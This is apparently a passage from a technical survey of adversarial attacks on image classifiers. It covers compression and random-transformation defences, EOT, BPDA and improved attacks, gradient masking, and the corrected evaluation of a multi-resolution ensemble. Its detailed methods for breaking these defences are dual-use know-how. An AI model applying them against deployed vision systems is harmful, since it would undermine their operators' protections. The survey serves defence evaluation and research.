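Chen and colleagues used this to prove robustness for individual images. They listed the pixels an attacker could flip, generated every combination of flips, and checked that the classifier labelled each one correctly. This checks every member of S(x), and it is feasible only if the list is short, since 30 pixels already allow about a billion combinations. With a budget of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, an attacker could flip at most 30 of the 784 pixels in 98.7% of the test images. They proved robustness for 96.43% of all test images, so no attack within that budget can succeed on those images, however the attacker computes gradients.

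The proof covered fewer images at larger budgets, 69% at 0.15 and only 4% at 0.3, mostly because there were too many combinations to check. But at 0.3, an ordinary classifier behind the two-level rounding still had 75% measured accuracy under BPDA, compared with 0% without the rounding.

This success doesn't carry over to photographs, whose pixel values have no wide gaps between them. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the allowed colours to fit the dataset. With 300 allowed colours, the attacker could produce about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded versions of the median CIFAR-10 image. According to them, spacing the colours farther apart makes them harder for an attacker to change but discards more of the detail that the classifier needs.

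### Compression in front of newer models

Some recent work still tests transformations against attacks that do not account for them. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that choose where to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a mild blur each cut the success rate of its targeted attacks to below 5% on both models tested, and JPEG lowered one model's clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25%. *MissClick* warns that these results do not establish robustness to an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

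*ARB4WM* (2026) ran both kinds of test on world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. JPEG and median filtering restored the most performance against unaware attackers, but they lost more of that benefit under adaptive attack than added Gaussian noise did. The paper's explanation is that both are fixed operations, which an attacker can model. None of the transformations eliminated the vulnerability.

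*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on image classifiers. It tests standard ImageNet classifiers with JPEG or one of several learned codecs, neural networks that compress and rebuild an image, placed in front of them. Some codecs are designed only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original. Others are also designed for *realism*, meaning that their output should be statistically like natural photographs, and they generate plausible texture where compression has removed the original. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 in per cent at a budget of 8/255. HiFiC and CRDR are the realistic codecs.

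| Codec | Clean images | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 5.19 | 10.01 | 0.24 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 78.72 | 3.18 | 0.02 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 57.59 | 9.01 | 27.24 | 4.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 56.84 | 6.65 | 32.19 | 7.98 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 23.92 | 50.77 | 26.64 |

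For JPEG, "PGD through the codec" uses a smooth version of the algorithm. Shin and Song had already used one to weaken the JPEG defence, according to *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025). The trained stand-in is a second network that learned to imitate the codec. The attack using it ran for 100 steps and the other attacks ran for 10, so its advantage may partly come from the longer search.

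JPEG offers almost no protection once the attacker accounts for it. With 400 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 1.44% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.26% at 4/255.

Hyperprior looks almost perfectly robust to PGD because of gradient masking, even though an attacker can differentiate it without any special technique and its gradient is neither zero nor undefined. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random numbers, the attack did about equally well, so the gradient carried no useful information. BPDA with the identity reduced accuracy to 3.18%.

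Compressing an image repeatedly has a similar effect. *Human Aligned Compression*, an earlier paper by the same group, had reported that repeated compression strengthened the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.92% under an attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds. Accuracy was 7.10% when the attacker built the images against a single round and submitted them to the 50-round defence.

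Only the high-realism codecs kept much accuracy. With CRDR applied to its inputs, ResNet-50 scored 19.22% at 4/255 and 6.46% at 8/255 after 400 steps of PGD. With CRDR's realism turned down, accuracy at 4/255 was 7.68%. Clean accuracy was also lower in that setting, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the classifier kept 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

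Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives real robustness rather than gradient masking, because almost every attack succeeds when the budget rises to 16/255 and the loss surface is no rougher with high realism than with low. Some of their other results suggest that the remaining accuracy is partly due to attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The loss was about six times as variable with either high or low realism as for the bare classifier. Accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.10% with 10 attack steps to 19.94% with 200, and was still falling slightly at 400. At 8/255, attacks using gradients from a less realistic setting of the codec reduced accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% using the codec's own gradients. They acknowledge in the appendix that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

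Compression might even make a classifier easier to attack by moving images closer to the boundary between classes. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* and report stronger attacks on compressed images. However, their attacker alters the image after compression, so the compression never filters the attack. Their default settings also give the one-step attack a perturbation budget of 0.02 on compressed images but only 0.01 on uncompressed ones.

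Räber and colleagues found that a codec can weaken a classifier that is already robust. They put CRDR in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Accuracy under attack fell for all eleven, by 4 to 6 points at 4/255 and by 5 to 8 points at 8/255. Without the codec, these models scored between 58% and 71% at 4/255, compared with about 36% for an ordinary ResNet-50 behind CRDR under a 10-step attack. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard the features that robust models use, or that these models may be too specialised in clean images and PGD noise to cope with a codec's output. They didn't test either explanation.

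## Attacks that optimise through random transformations

A random transformation changes an image differently on each run, for example rotating it by 3 degrees one time and by 20 the next. An attacker who knows every detail of the procedure still can't predict which rotation, crop or noise pattern the defence will apply. A reliable adversarial example therefore has to work for most of the possible transformations, and the attacker has to search for it using a gradient that changes at every evaluation.

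### Averaging the gradient

*Expectation over transformation* (EOT) deals with this by attacking the average. The attacker looks for a change that raises E[L(f(T(x)), y)], where the average runs over all the random choices the transformation can make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n random draws of the transformation, T₁ to Tₙ:

∇ₓ E[L(f(T(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(Tᵢ(x)), y)

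At each PGD step, the attacker samples n new random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves the image in the direction of the sign of the average gradient.

Each draw's gradient is the true average gradient, or signal, plus noise that varies between draws. If the draws are independent, averaging n of them keeps the signal the same but cuts the noise by a factor of √n, because the noise partly cancels. If one draw has noise ten times as large as the signal, it takes 100 draws to make the two equal and 10,000 to bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal. *Stochastic Security* gives 10 to 30 draws as the usual range, which in this example would leave the noise at about two to three times the signal.

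PGD can make progress with gradients this poor. Suppose the noise in a pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation ten times the signal. A single draw then gives the right sign 54% of the time, and an average of 100 draws gives it 84% of the time. An attacker who uses one draw per step moves the pixel the right way in about 54 steps out of 100 and the wrong way in 46, a net gain of eight steps. Over 1,000 steps, the net gain is about 80, with a standard deviation of only about 32. Taking many small steps therefore also averages out the noise. Large steps do this less well, because the pixel keeps hitting its perturbation limit and the earlier steps lose their effect.

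### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding in 2018, and it came second in the 2017 NeurIPS competition on defences. For a classifier that takes 299 by 299 pixel images, the defence resizes the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side. It then places the image at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame and fills the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

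According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, the defence's designers tried three attacks. One ignored the defence, one assumed a single fixed pattern, and the strongest optimised against a small fixed set of patterns. The strongest attack reduced the InceptionV3 network's accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had classified correctly before the attack. The designers dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

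EOT reduced the 32.8% to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and counted as successful only if the defended model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

*Obfuscated Gradients* attributes the earlier failure to overfitting. An image optimised against a handful of fixed patterns can exploit details of those patterns and fail on the rest. Drawing new patterns at every step avoids this, even when there are many possible patterns, because the error in the average gradient depends on how many draws the attacker makes and how much their gradients differ. The paper also argues that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

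Gao and colleagues later tested whether the averaging was necessary. The EOT attack had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues used 200 steps with one draw each and still succeeded every time. Against the random cropping defence from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, one crop per step succeeded 99.0% of the time, compared with 100% for 30 crops per step, once they had cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. They also tested a defence that rotates the image by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Fifty steps with one draw each succeeded on every image, as did ten steps with five draws each.

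Ordinary PGD can therefore handle the randomness in these defences, as long as it samples a new transformation at each step. Random resizing and padding had looked fairly strong because its designers tested it with an attack that reused the same few patterns, not because noise overwhelmed the gradient.

### Measuring the noise

Some transformations do produce enough gradient noise to make averaging worthwhile. Gao and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, enough to obscure most of the detail, and attacked classifiers trained to label such images. Targeted attacks with 100 steps, averaging gradients over ten random draws per step, succeeded 40.3% of the time. Attacks with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, which use the same number of gradients, succeeded 34.8% of the time. At half that noise level, PGD without averaging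 did well if it ran for more steps. Single draws worked best with small steps, while averaged gradients allowed larger ones.

Comparing the gradients of different draws gives more direct evidence. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text. At each step of the attacks studied, the optimiser compares a new random crop of the image it is altering with a new random crop of a target image. The paper reports the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive crops, measured in the region they share. A similarity of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

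Over 200 runs, the similarity between gradients from one step to the next was close to zero. The changing target, which has no counterpart in an attack on an ordinary classifier, caused part of this. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the target crop and varied only the crop of the altered image, the similarity still fell below 0.1 once the two crops shared less than 80% of the area they jointly covered, even when they contained mostly the same pixels.

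A tester can use these similarities to work out how many draws an attack needs to average before running it. If two gradients share a signal and have independent noise r times as large, their average similarity is 1/(1 + r²). A similarity of 0.1 means that the noise is three times the signal, and averaging nine draws reduces it to the size of the signal. For any measured similarity s, this takes 1/s − 1 draws. In the earlier example, with noise ten times the signal, the similarity would be about 0.01.

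The rule assumes that the draws are independent. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound on the variance that remains after averaging K draws:

variance ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single draw, and ρ is the average correlation between the noise in different draws. With independent draws, ρ is zero and the noise falls by √K as before. If ρ is 0.05, the bound guarantees only that 100 draws cut the noise by a factor of about 4 rather than 10, and further draws add little. Reusing a fixed set of patterns at every step has a similar effect across steps, because the noise is much the same each time and doesn't average out. The attack that left random resizing and padding at 32.8% had this flaw.

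These attacks mostly targeted vision transformers, which divide an image into patches along a fixed grid. Zhao and colleagues attribute the noise to this grid, since even a tiny shift changes the contents of the patches and how the network relates them to one another. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gradient pattern stayed consistent when the crops largely overlapped. Gao and colleagues defeated cropping, resizing and rotation with one random draw per step, but they attacked convolutional networks, and the same attack might need more averaging against a transformer.

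The measurement supports one part of the noise explanation, that random crops can make successive gradients nearly unrelated. It doesn't show that the noise makes attacks fail. The crops were also part of the attack, not a defence.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A defender can combine many random transformations if one is too predictable. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence from 2019, picks several operations at random from a large pool, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. The pool includes blurs, added noise, JPEG compression, colour changes, crops and swirls. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Some of the operations have no useful derivative, so their attack used BPDA with learned stand-ins.

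In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT because the original code and weights were not public. They trained their version, which applies ten operations to each image, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then attacked it with EOT, using 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, and varied only how the attack obtained its gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

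| Operations in the pool | Clean images | Learned stand-ins | Identity | Exact gradients where they exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of BaRT's | 88.10 | 52.32 | 36.49 | 25.24 |
| Only those with a derivative | 87.43 | 65.28 | 41.25 | 26.06 |

Every column in the first row tests the same model, so the same features reach the classifier. More than half of the model's apparent robustness to attacks that use the learned stand-ins disappears when the attack uses better gradients. Comparing the two rows in the last column suggests that the operations without derivatives added no protection of their own.

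The learned stand-ins did worse than the identity, which is surprising because a trained stand-in gave the stronger attack on the codecs that Räber and colleagues tested. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several reasons. In each stand-in network, an output pixel depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves content across a picture 224 pixels wide. The networks had also learned from unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other operations had already changed. And because the attack multiplies the derivatives of all ten operations together, one bad stand-in can ruin the whole gradient.

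### A better search against a tuned defence

BaRT's weakness might have come from a poor choice of operations. To rule this out, Sitawarin and colleagues used an automated search to choose the strength and frequency of each operation to maximise accuracy under attack. The resulting Imagenette defence applies 14 operations from a pool of 18, all of which are differentiable or have a smooth replacement. They tested this defence and a similarly tuned one for CIFAR-10 against three attacks. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

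| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46 | 61.13 |
| Plain EOT | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| Improved attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

AutoAttack does badly because it was built for models that always give the same answer for the same image. It usually stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, but a model with a random defence may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Even if every image misclassified at least once counts as a success for the attack, the Imagenette model keeps 77.34% accuracy.

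The improved attack differs from plain EOT in four ways. First, it averages the class scores over the draws, then raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the correct one's. Plain EOT instead computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses. With the usual loss, a draw in which the classifier is confidently right produces a very small gradient, so draws that already fool the classifier dominate the average. Second, the improved attack gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, which skip over blocks of layers and give more consistent gradients. Third, it keeps running averages of past gradients (momentum) at several speeds. Fourth, all the draws within a step apply their operations in the same order.

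The result depends on more than one of the changes. The new loss and the emphasis on shortcuts leave accuracy at 51% without momentum. Using momentum without the new loss lowers accuracy to 23%, but much more slowly than the full attack does.

The gradients were noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues report that the gradient signs had a variance of 0.97 under plain EOT. Since each sign is either +1 or −1, this implies an average similarity of only about 0.03 between two draws. By the rule above, the attack would need roughly 30 draws for the signal to equal the noise, but it used ten. Keeping the order of operations fixed within a step lowered the variance to 0.94, which doubles the similarity and halves the number of draws needed. That change alone reduced accuracy under EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.

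But noise can't explain everything, because more draws barely affected plain EOT. With 200 steps, accuracy was 74.81% with five draws per step and 76.06% with 20. For the new loss with the emphasis on shortcuts, the same increase lowered accuracy from 66.93% to 59.61%. Averaging over more draws evidently helps only if the attack's objective is useful.

Plain EOT also appeared to have converged, although the improved attack found adversarial examples within the budget for nearly all images. Increasing plain EOT from 200 to 800 steps lowered accuracy only from 73.36% to 71.70%, which could lead a tester to conclude that about 70% of images had no such example.

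### What each kind of randomness contributes

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained separate Imagenette defences, each using one group of operations. They attacked these defences with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, at a budget of 16/255.

| Operations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 80.93% | 8.35% |
| Lossy compression | 83.56% | 3.56% |
| Geometric changes | 88.42% | 0.83% |
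| Colour changes | 94.40% | 0% |
| Blurs | 97.32% | 0% |
| Edge detection | 97.64% | 0% |
| Stylisation, such as sharpening | 98.31% | 0% |

The result for blurs bears most directly on the three-step claim, since a blur is meant to delete the fine patterns that attacks supposedly need. A classifier trained on randomly blurred images was highly accurate on clean images but got every attacked image wrong. Either harmful patterns survive the blur or the retrained classifier relies on other fragile ones, and in both cases the optimiser found them despite the randomness. The attack budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one, so the table doesn't show whether blurring offers some protection against smaller changes.

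The small amounts of accuracy left in the top three rows may not reflect real robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues expect them to fall to zero as well if the attack runs for longer.

### The accuracy that remains on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the improved attack lowered accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%. The tuned defence still gave the right answer on more than a third of the images it classified correctly without an attack. The remaining accuracy could reflect real robustness, or the improved attack could be failing on CIFAR-10 as plain EOT did on Imagenette.

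The two attacks differ by 64 points on Imagenette and by 4 on CIFAR-10. If noise or a poor objective still badly hampered the search on CIFAR-10, a method that fixes both should have made a bigger difference there. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained both defences further on adversarial examples from a 50-step version of their attack. This raised accuracy under attack from 29.91% to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette. They attribute the small gain on Imagenette to the attack being too weak to produce useful training examples in 50 steps. By the same reasoning, the attack did produce useful examples on CIFAR-10.

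Caution is also warranted because even the improved attack needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy begins to level off. The comparison of losses, draws and momentum methods used Imagenette, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best momentum setting varies between datasets and sets of transformations. Both attacks also depend on gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free method, but its overall result on this defence was far too weak to show whether they do.

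Most of the remainder seems more likely to come from real but modest robustness, which is at most 29.91%. Either way, the tuned defence is much less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, scoring 14 points below an ordinary classifier's 95.10%. Two versions of adversarial training without random transformations have about the same clean accuracy as the defence, between 81% and 82%, and keep 45.30% and 46.89% accuracy under attack.

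### Whether training for accuracy gives the protection back

Gao and colleagues' argument about invariance implies that random transformations lose their effect as the classifier learns to handle them. Their main experiment on photographs appears to support this, since attacks succeeded on nearly every image after fine-tuning.

But that experiment used one draw per step and no averaging, so it can't show how much protection there was before fine-tuning. The low success rate at that stage is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks may have failed only because the gradients were too noisy. Gao and colleagues observed that classifiers trained with more noise produced smoother adversarial changes, and concluded that the training also smooths the gradient. The same attack could then succeed more often after fine-tuning simply because the search had become easier. Gao and colleagues defend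 the design by arguing that any fixed attack, weak or strong, shows the same trend. The high success rate after fine-tuning is still solid evidence of vulnerability.

In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues did average over 20 draws per step. They added random noise to the image and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD with a budget of 8/255, before and after training the classifier on noisy images. The noise level is a standard deviation on a scale of 0 to 1, and an attack succeeds if it reaches its target class.

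| Noise level | Clean accuracy before | Attack success before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

Gao and colleagues read this as further support for the trade-off, since attacks succeed more often at every noise level after training. But with noise of 0.25 or more, the untrained classifier was close to guessing among the ten classes, making it too inaccurate to be useful. Attacks on it failed because the noise had obscured almost everything in the image, including the attacker's change. After training, the model with noise of 0.50 classified 71.1% of clean images correctly and resisted most of the attacks. Because the attacks were targeted, this result overstates its robustness, but training clearly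 didn't remove all the protection.

In its strict form, the argument assumes invariance for every draw and every input, which no useful classifier can have under Gaussian noise. Such noise can in principle turn any image into almost any other, so the classifier would have to give all images the same label. A useful classifier can be invariant only near the images it was trained on, and even there its output must stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. Training with noise therefore tends to make the classifier somewhat resistant to small changes, and this resistance is also the basis of the guarantees from random noise. Invariance to flips or rotations does not require it, because a classifier can treat an image and its mirror image alike even if a slight change to both alters its output sharply.

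The Imagenette results fit this distinction. Accuracy under attack was highest with added noise and zero with the groups of operations that barely affected clean accuracy. Across the whole table, accuracy under attack falls as clean accuracy rises. The invariance argument predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it from the broader tension between clean and robust accuracy, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

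Adversarial training of the tuned CIFAR-10 defence raised accuracy under attack by 11 points and lowered clean accuracy only from 81.12% to 80.69%, which is harder to reconcile with a strict trade-off. For a fixed transformation, Chen and colleagues had likewise found that retraining on rounded images improved accuracy under attack at a small budget. Robustness therefore depends on how a classifier is trained to handle a transformation as well as on how accurately it classifies transformed images.

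Gao and colleagues' warning still applies to most of the defences in this section. Once training had restored high clean accuracy under random blurs, crops and colour changes, attacks almost always succeeded. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* similarly concluded from its own case studies that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it. Gao and colleagues suggest one such reason. A defence could split the task into independent parts, such as separate frequency ranges, so that a change that fools the classifier on one part doesn't carry over to the others. Choosing among the parts at random would then force the attacker to spread the budget over all of them.

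## What the optimiser finds when transformations are part of the model

An attack's success rate measures how often the search worked, while the resulting images give evidence of what kind of change it found. If a transformation removes fragile patterns, an optimiser that works through it should need patterns that people can recognise. Researchers first saw such an effect in work unrelated to defences.

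### Feature visualisation

*Feature visualisation* is a way to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. An optimiser starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the output of one unit or the score of one class. This is adversarial optimisation without a perturbation budget.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet, the network from the panda example. Plain optimisation produced noise and fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activated the network. Longer runs also brought out some of what the unit detects in real photographs, but the fine patterns still dominated. They thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples.

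When they transformed the image at random before each step, much of the noise disappeared, and patterns such as fur, eyes and balls became recognisable. They shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. As in EOT, the optimiser now had to find an image that worked under most of these transformations. A change of coordinates that makes fine detail slower to form also contributed to the published images.

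Olah and colleagues do not fully understand where the noise comes from, but they think an important part of it comes from layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient. That would explain why small shifts help. Moving the picture by one pixel changes how it lines up with the checkerboard, so the checkerboard mostly cancels over many random shifts, while a broad curve hardly moves relative to its width.

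In these experiments, the optimisation still found images that strongly excited the unit, but they differed from those found without transformations. The transformations were part of the search, not the network, so GoogLeNet itself was unchanged. An attack that left them out would have fooled it as easily as before.

### A defence built from noisy copies

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes similar transformations part of the classifier. The defence shrinks each 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, then enlarges the copies back to full size. Each version, including the original-resolution one, receives random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and slight random changes in contrast and colour. The network, a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, takes all four versions stacked as 12 colour channels.

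The stack includes a full-resolution copy, so shrinking the other copies doesn't delete any fine detail. Only the noise and the other random changes can obscure fine patterns, although training may make the network rely more on the coarse copies.

The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each one. When they attacked the final prediction at 8/255, most of the intermediate classifiers were still correct. For example, classifiers on the middle layers still labelled an image "dog" when the final prediction had changed to "car". Attacks on early layers likewise failed to fool late layers. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't rule out a change within the budget that fools most of them at once.

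A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median score across predictors, or the third highest when the predictors are layers of one network. The class with the highest result wins.

The aim is to stop one badly fooled predictor from deciding the outcome. In this invented example, an attack has fooled only predictor C.

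| Predictor | Dog | Car | Dog after step 1 | Car after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

Averaging the original scores gives 3 for "dog" and 8.3 for "car", so C's scores outweigh the others and the result is "car". Under CrossMax, step 2 changes nothing here, and the medians are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so the result is "dog", the correct label.

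The rule also affects the gradient. In the example, the gap between the two classes depends only on predictor B, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool A. In a larger ensemble, the predictor that determines a class's score can change from one step to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and count it as an advantage, but it is also a reason to suspect gradient masking.

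Their strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. They reported robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained models in the RobustBench ranking. The CIFAR-10 result has a standard error of about 4 points because it came from only 128 images. For CIFAR-100, the same table lists 40.63% and 37.32% for the two component attacks, both lower than the reported 48.16%, probably because the random model classified the attacked images a second time.

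### Recognisable attacks as a sign of robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also cited how their attacks looked as evidence. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

In one experiment, an optimiser altered CIFAR-100 photographs towards other classes over 400 steps and could change pixels by up to 128/255. It turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. It made a cloud into a snowy mountain by adding a dark outline, and an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and making it spikier. When the optimisation started from a plain grey image, it produced recognisable pictures of the target classes. The same procedure on an ordinary ResNet152 produced noise.

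A budget of 128/255 is 16 times the 8/255 used to measure robustness. Any accurate classifier will label a real picture of an apple "apple", so recognisable solutions exist for every such classifier once the permitted change is large enough. The experiment shows that this search reached them, but not that the model would resist every change within 8/255.

One of their comparisons counts against the hypothesis. They ran the grey-image procedure on the adversarially trained network that led RobustBench on CIFAR-100, and got suggestive patterns but no real images. Judging by the images, the multi-resolution network should therefore be more robust. But the version that produced recognisable pictures appears to be the one without CrossMax, and they reported only 25.00% robust accuracy for that version on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.67% for the adversarially trained network.

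### The adaptive evaluation and its correction

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking. On a CIFAR-100 model with some adversarial training, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average, and robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much bigger drop. However, both versions kept the random noise and shifts, which could mask the gradients of both. Comparing two models under one attack can't show whether that attack misses adversarial examples. A more direct check is to place a known adversarial example within the perturbation budget and see whether the attack finds it.

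Another of their experiments already suggested that CrossMax makes the search harder. They combined ten ordinary ResNet18 networks and attacked them at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with the median alone and 22% with both subtractions added. CrossMax doesn't change which patterns the ten networks respond to, so this gain can't come from removing features. Either the attacker has to fool more of the networks at once, or the gradient has become less useful.

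Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested the full defence with attacks designed for it. They examined the loss around an image with the randomness on, with it fixed, and averaged over many draws. Comparing these can separate the sources of masking. With the randomness on, the loss surface is rough because the same image gets a different loss each time. Fixing the random draw removes this roughness, so any that remains must come from the network or from CrossMax. Averaging gives the loss that an EOT attack maximises. Zhang and colleagues concluded that both the randomness and CrossMax caused severe gradient masking.

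In their corrected results at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. So about four-fifths of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10, and seven-tenths on CIFAR-100, was due to the original attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed. The remaining accuracy is far below that of the best adversarially trained models.

The first version of the evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack exceeded the perturbation limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced this to the attack's use of up to 20 rounds of PGD, each of which kept its changes within 8 levels of the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The largest change grew to 15.8 levels after two rounds and 23.6 after three, and could in principle reach 160.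 The evaluators acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and later corrected the results.

Fort also ran his own attacks within the proper budget. He tested a version of the defence that used all 54 layers of a ResNet152 and was stronger than the demonstration model in the first evaluation. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, while the original paper had reported 46.29% for a self-ensemble of this kind. His note predates the corrected evaluation, and the two sets of figures come from different models and attacks, but both show that the original numbers were much too high.

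In the same note, Fort argued that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people labelled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. This challenges the usual assumption that an attack within the budget leaves the true label unchanged, and CIFAR images are so small and blurry that the assumption may sometimes fail. But we can't tell how often it fails from two images and a restricted choice of answers. Such failures are also unlikely to explain most of the loss of accuracy, since the best adversarially trained model still labels nearly three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the same budget.

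### Why robust models have interpretable gradients

We have good reason to expect a connection between robustness and meaningful gradients. In a linear classifier, every weight adds to how far an L∞ attacker can shift the score, so adversarial training penalises every weight. A pattern is worth using only if it helps the classifier by more than the attacker can take away. This favours patterns with strong contrast in real photographs, which people can usually see too. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights, so a picture of the gradient resembles the patterns that distinguish the classes. Deep networks behave similarly to the extent that they are nearly linear around each image.

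The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a gradient can leave out patterns that the model still uses. Take the earlier linear example, where a is an image's coarse detail and b its fine detail, and suppose that the classifier rounds b to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before computing its score:

score = 0.6a + 0.8·round(b)

For an image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, b rounds to 0.5 and the score is 0.7. The gradient is (0.6, 0), as if the classifier ignored the fine detail, b. An attacker who follows this gradient changes only the coarse detail, a, and has to change it by about 1.17 to make the score negative. A change to b alone can do this at less than half that size. Lowering b by 0.56 takes it to −0.26, which rounds to −0.5, and the score falls to −0.1.

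Gradient masking can therefore make attacks look more meaningful. If a defence hides the gradient of fine patterns but leaves that of coarse ones, the optimiser will draw coarse, recognisable shapes and miss smaller changes that would have worked. This may have happened with the multi-resolution defence, since random noise and shifts disturb the gradient of fine patterns the most. If so, gradient masking caused both the recognisable pictures and the high accuracy under standard attacks.

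### The same model, searched in different ways

What an attack looks like also depends on how the optimiser represents the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed this by optimising an image to match the caption "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Changing the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts as well brought out the shapes of buildings. The image became fully recognisable when they also built it as a sum of components at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels.

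Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into a method of generating images from CLIP without training a generator. The optimiser adjusts all the components P_r together, where r is the resolution, and the image is

I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ resize(P_r) )

A tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. In the standard setting, the search takes only 100 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels, added noise and 32 transformed copies per step. The resulting pictures are recognisable, and their contrast falls with increasing frequency roughly as it does in photographs.

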